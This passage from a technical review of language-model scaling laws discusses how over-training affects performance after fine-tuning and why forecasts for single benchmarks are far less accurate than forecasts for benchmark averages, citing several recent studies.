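Both methods predict scores only for base models. Gadre and colleagues name this as a limitation and leave open whether over-training is still worthwhile after fine-tuning, the further training that teaches a base model to follow instructions or do a particular job. The question matters because most people use fine-tuned models.

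Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that over-training can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, an effect they call catastrophic overtraining. They fine-tuned each of several checkpoints from the training of OLMo-1B, an open model, on the same example conversations. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token version on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. It also did worse on several standard benchmarks.

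Those checkpoints have multipliers of about 2,300 and 3,000, far beyond the range Gadre and colleagues tested. Springer and colleagues did not see the effect in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens, a multiplier of around 430. Taken alone, the result is a reason for caution about extreme over-training of small models.

Their explanation is that longer training makes a model more fragile. They trained models with 15M to 90M parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models trained for longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. Past some point the extra damage outweighed the improvement in the base model, and on some tasks this happened even when they tuned the learning rate for each model.

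Later work links the fragility to the learning rate during the original training. Developers usually lower it towards the end, which reduces the loss but also leaves the model in a sharper minimum, where small changes to the weights raise the loss more. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) studied this in open models, mostly with 1B to 3B parameters. In SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning rose suddenly when the learning rate began to fall. They conclude that this decay, and not the number of tokens alone, drives the problem, though they acknowledge the evidence is correlational.

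Learning rate decay is unlikely to fully explain the effect. In their small-model experiments, Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero for every token budget, and the models trained on more tokens were still more fragile.

A developer who uses either scaling law to choose a training recipe, by predicted loss or by predicted base-model error, can pick the one that performs worse after fine-tuning. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained 1B models on 2 trillion tokens with and without learning rate decay. The model without decay had a higher loss and scored 1.5 points lower on benchmarks than the best model with decay, but scored 0.7 points higher after fine-tuning.

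Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, instead changed the optimiser to favour flatter minima. They used it for the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo-2-1B's training. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model lost 31% less of its benchmark performance than a model trained the standard way. It also lost 40% less when they compressed its weights to four bits. Developers over-train models to make them cheap to run and often compress them for the same reason, so the compression result may matter as much as the fine-tuning one.

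At more moderate multipliers, studies mainly find that the gains run out. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) pretrained 1B models on 20 to 320 billion tokens, completing the learning-rate decay each time, then trained them further on mathematics. With a majority vote over 16 answers from each fine-tuned model, accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 8% to 15% as pretraining increased from 20 to 80 billion tokens, but only to 17% at 320 billion. Some scores on other kinds of reasoning fell after 160 billion. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which longer pretraining kept lowering the loss on the fine-tuning task while loss on other chat data levelled off or rose slightly.

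Over-training can still be worthwhile. At equal pretraining compute, Qi and colleagues' 1B model trained on 320 billion tokens scored 14.1% on mathematics after fine-tuning, while their 4B model trained on 80 billion tokens scored 11.3%. This comparison is a little suspect because the 4B model also did slightly worse than a 1B model trained on the same 80 billion tokens. Roberts and colleagues found that their over-trained models were harder to fine-tune but still had an advantage under repeated sampling afterward.

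## Why single tasks are harder to predict than their average

Gadre and colleagues also used the error law to forecast individual benchmarks, but much less accurately. The relative errors for the three 6.9B models were all below 3% on the 17-task average, while most of the single-task errors in the table are far higher. LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. OpenBook QA, which is not among the 17 tasks, is a set of four-option science questions.

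| Benchmark | Trained on C4 | Trained on RedPajama | Trained on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.58% | 25.73% | 81.96% |
| ARC-Easy | 28.96% | 5.21% | 26.06% |
| LAMBADA | 15.01% | 14.39% | 16.55% |
| OpenBook QA | 16.80% | 8.44% | 1.92% |

A forecast with a relative error of 80% is close to useless. If a model got 65% of HellaSwag questions right, its error would be 35%, and the forecast would be off by 28 percentage points. HellaSwag has 10,042 questions, so the chance selection of questions could explain only about half a point of that.

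The fit is the more likely cause. Each curve has three constants fitted to only six runs, and on a task like HellaSwag most of those small models probably score near chance, which leaves one or two runs to determine the shape. The paper also gives results without the 1.4B run, and some of the errors change greatly. The HellaSwag error for RefinedWeb falls from 82% to 6.5%, while the OpenBook QA error for C4 rises from 17% to 96%. Dropping the run improved eight of the twelve single-task forecasts but made the forecasts of all three averages worse. The largest run should be the most informative, so some of the single-task results, both good and bad, are probably accidents.

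In the first version of the paper, Gadre and colleagues reported relative prediction errors on MMLU of 0.12% for RedPajama, 0.77% for RefinedWeb and 2.82% for C4. MMLU has four options per question, so a model that guesses gets about 75% of the answers wrong. If the small models and the 6.9B model all perform near chance, a predicted error rate of 75% is almost exactly right. Even if the large model's error rate had fallen to 73%, that prediction would have a relative error of under 3% while missing the entire improvement. A low prediction error here shows only that the large model had barely begun to learn the task, and doesn't help predict when performance will improve. The revised version replaces MMLU with ARC-Easy and LAMBADA.

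### Three shapes of curve

Gadre and colleagues plotted error against C4 loss for each of the 46 tasks and pointed out three patterns. On ARC-Easy, error falls along a smooth exponential curve, much like the average. On CS algorithms, a BIG-bench task in which the model has to write out its answer, the curve looks like a step. On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice math problems, every model scores close to chance.

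The step is the hardest case to forecast. Results from models before the step don't show that it is coming, so a curve fitted to them predicts that their trend will continue. A curve fitted to a few points on both sides can make the opposite error, by continuing a steep fall that has already ended.

### How an average can be smooth when its parts are not

The paper shows that averages are predictable but doesn't explain why. Two effects probably contribute. The numbers below are invented to illustrate them.

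One reason is that misses in opposite directions cancel in the average. Suppose a developer forecasts errors of 50%, 60% and 40% on three tasks, and the model's actual errors are 40%, 65% and 45%. The forecasts are off by 25%, 8% and 11% in relative terms, but the forecast average and the actual average are both 50%. With 17 tasks, independent misses of around 10 points each would leave the average off by only about 2.4 points. Real misses are not independent, because all the forecasts rely on the same few small models, so they probably cancel less than this.

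Averaging also turns sudden drops at different losses into a gradual decline. If error on five tasks drops suddenly from 80% to 30%, one task at each of the losses 4.5, 4.0, 3.5, 3.0 and 2.5, the average error falls by only 10 percentage points at a time.

| Loss | 4.75 | 4.25 | 3.75 | 3.25 | 2.75 | 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks past their step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Average error | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% |

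No single task's error falls steadily as loss drops, but the average error falls by 10 percentage points for every 0.5 drop in loss. A developer whose best model has a loss of 3.25 could extend that line and correctly forecast an average error of 30% at a loss of 2.25, even though two of the five tasks have not improved so far.

That forecast succeeds only because the last two steps occur when expected. If they never occurred, the average would stay at 50% and the forecast would be 20 points too optimistic. A larger and more varied set of tasks reduces this risk because each late step has less effect on the average, but the error law does not rule it out.

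The average also doesn't show which tasks improve. In this example, a model that has mastered any four of the five tasks has an average error of 40%, so a developer who needs one particular task can't tell from the average whether the model has mastered it. The average can even improve when larger models do worse on one task, as long as the others improve enough to make up for it.

### A re-examination of the 46 tasks

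How many of the individual curves are regular enough to extrapolate? Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the public results of the 104 models to find out. They called a task predictable if its results lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. The error law has this form, because error plotted against exp(−γL) is a straight line. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, qualified. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

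- inverse, where models get worse as loss falls;
- nonmonotonic, where the trend changes direction;
- noisy, where models improve but the results scatter widely;
- trendless, where performance has no clear relation to loss;
- breakthrough, where an S-shaped curve fits better, which is hard to extrapolate from its flat part.

Lourie and colleagues give no numerical cut-off for how closely a task must follow a line, so another analyst could get a somewhat different count. At least two of their 18 tasks are not among the paper's 17, because one of the 17, Commonsense QA (a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge), has a nonmonotonic curve. Evidently, a task can be unpredictable even when small models do better than chance on it.

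The two papers' findings are mostly compatible, even though their titles seem to contradict each other. Gadre and colleagues claimed predictability only for averages, described single tasks as much noisier, and left forecasts for them to future work. The re-examination quantifies that limitation. Its results are more of a problem for anyone who took "scale reliably on downstream tasks" to mean that performance on a particular benchmark would be predictable.

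The 39% figure is also specific to these fairly small models. Some of the 28 tasks may have been too hard for them, and stronger models might show a clear trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites the result as "as little as 39%", which seems the right way to read it. The study classifies the shapes of curves but doesn't measure the error of a forecast from each one, so a task outside the 18 isn't necessarily impossible to predict.

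### Changing the test text or the test software

Lourie and colleagues found that the text used to measure loss can change which training collection looks better. They compared models trained on C4 and on RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4 text, both sets of models did equally well on HellaSwag at a given loss. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the C4-trained models appeared to do much better at the same loss. On CoQA, which asks conversational questions about a passage, the RedPajama-trained models looked better with loss measured on C4 text, but the C4-trained models looked better with loss measured on code.

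Only the horizontal axis changed, not the models' answers. C4 contains little code, so a C4-trained model probably has to be stronger overall to reach the same loss on code, and a stronger model will do better on a reading test. If so, the reversal is not evidence that either collection is better. It shows that comparing training sets at equal loss can mislead, as Gadre and colleagues had also warned. Loss seems to be a much safer guide when the training data is held fixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites evidence that it then tracks capability across changes in model size, architecture and even the way the text is split into tokens.

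A task can also change category from one project to another. DataDecide is a set of models that Ian Magnusson and colleagues released in 2025 to study the choice of training data. Lourie and colleagues measured the C4 loss of 200 DataDecide checkpoints, from models with 20M to 1B parameters, and compared DataDecide with the 104-model suite on the ten tasks the two projects share. Three behaved differently. Commonsense QA was nonmonotonic in the 104-model suite but followed a clean curve in DataDecide. BoolQ had a visible trend in the 104-model suite but none in DataDecide, where the models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal one. MMLU improved in both, but the curve's shape and the amount of noise were quite different.

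The cause of these differences is hard to identify because so much else varied. Lourie and colleagues list the architecture, the prompts, the number of worked examples and the question format, and the 104-model suite also offered fewer answer options on Commonsense QA. The cause may not matter much to a developer, who cannot look up whether a benchmark is predictable and has to check with the same models and test software that will produce the final score.

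The test software also had an incorrect answer key for SIQA, a set of questions about social situations. MosaicML fixed it in version 0.5.0 of its evaluation suite, but Lourie and colleagues found that at least some of the original experiments used version 0.4.0. SIQA is one of the 46 tasks but not one of the 17, so the error doesn't affect the headline results. It hardly affects the 46-task average either, since even a 30-point error on one task would change that average by less than 0.7 points. Lourie and colleagues say they left SIQA out of their analyses, though they still give the number of tasks as 46. With 45 tasks, the predictable share would be 40%.

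### Forecasting accuracy through a task's own loss

Some of the irregularity comes from the way multiple-choice tests turn probabilities into scores. Schaeffer et al. (2025), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed this calculation step by step for five model families and twelve benchmarks. They found that the link between the results and scale weakened, and attributed this to the steps that compare the right answer with a few specific wrong ones.

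Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 20% and the most likely wrong answer 25%. A larger model gives them 30% and 35%. The larger model is better at predicting the right answer but still gets the question wrong. If the wrong answer's probability had risen only to 28%, the larger model would have got it right. To forecast accuracy, a developer therefore also needs to know how the probabilities of wrong answers change, and average loss on web text contains little information about that.

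A partial remedy is to measure loss on the benchmark itself. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) first predicted a model's loss on a task's correct answers, then converted that loss into accuracy on the same task. They fitted both steps to a "ladder" of small models and forecast the accuracy of two over-trained models, a 7B trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13B trained on 5 trillion. Training the ladder took about 1% of the compute used for the two larger models. On HellaSwag, the forecasts were off by 1.2 percentage points for the 7B model and 2.1 for the 13B.

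Those figures are not directly comparable with the 26% to 82% in the table above. Gadre and colleagues divide the miss by the model's error rate, while Bhagia and colleagues report absolute misses in points and divide by accuracy when they give relative errors. For a model that gets 80% of questions right, a miss of 1.2 points is 1.5% of its accuracy but 6% of its error rate, and a miss of 2.1 points is about 10% of its error rate. Even when its miss is divided by the error rate, the ladder did far better on HellaSwag.

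The task-specific loss may not be the only reason for this success. One per cent of the compute for two such large runs is roughly 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, about 20 times what Gadre and colleagues used to fit the error law and nearly as much as their whole 6.9B target run. Small models trained with that much compute probably score well above chance on HellaSwag, so the curve doesn't have to extrapolate as far. HellaSwag was also one of the easier tasks to predict. Predictions missed by about two points or less on four of the eight tasks that Bhagia and colleagues tried, but by an average of 6.9 points on the other four. The tasks that were harder to predict were often those whose scores fluctuated between checkpoints.

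*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) also reports that accuracy on single tasks varies considerably between checkpoints, especially for small models. Bits per byte, a loss-based score for the same tasks, generally gave smoother curves. Still, forecasting a single task doesn't strictly require predicting loss first, since Krajewski and colleagues forecast 12 separate benchmarks from compute alone.

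### Learning the shape of the curve from past runs

If no single formula covers all the shapes, another option is to predict the curves without one. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), a group that includes all three researchers from the re-examination, trained a small neural network to continue accuracy curves. Its inputs are the accuracies measured so far, the amount of compute between measurements, and the probabilities the language model assigns to 256,000 individual tokens of held-out text. They trained it on 9,504 curves, from 144 DataDecide training runs with 66 tasks each. Given the accuracies from the first 20% of a new run, the network predicts the rest.

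The network's mean absolute error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for logistic (S-shaped) laws that Hu and colleagues fitted separately to each task. The logistic laws had the advantage of using the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict. The gap was wider on HellaSwag, at 0.5 points against 4.0. The network also did better on 13 tasks held out of its training, and on models of up to 12B parameters, although the largest model in its training data had 1B. On BoolQ, however, a more flexible formula with a break in the curve did slightly better than the network.

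MMLU subjects dominate the overall average because they make up 57 of the 66 tasks. Accuracy on them varies so little that always guessing the mean of the training runs is off by only 3.9 points. The network still has the advantage on the other nine tasks, where its average error is 1.8 points, compared with 3.6 for the logistic laws.

About 90% of the improvement came from replacing the formula with a network that uses the accuracy history, and only about 10% from the token probabilities. The method is of limited use for planning because it needs the first fifth of the run it predicts, whereas the error law gives a forecast before that run starts. It seems better suited to deciding which of several runs to continue. The network correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score on a task 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic laws.

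Past accuracy scores are of little use for forecasting when they are all near zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses this by adding hints to the benchmark questions. Accuracy then rises smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that score close to zero without any. A developer can use small models' scores with hints to fit one formula for accuracy as a function of model scale and hint level, then set the hint level to zero to forecast a large model's score on the original questions. The method produced accurate forecasts even when all the small models scored zero on the unmodified benchmark. It assumes that extra help and extra scale affect accuracy in related ways, which may not hold for a task where hints let a model skip the hard part.
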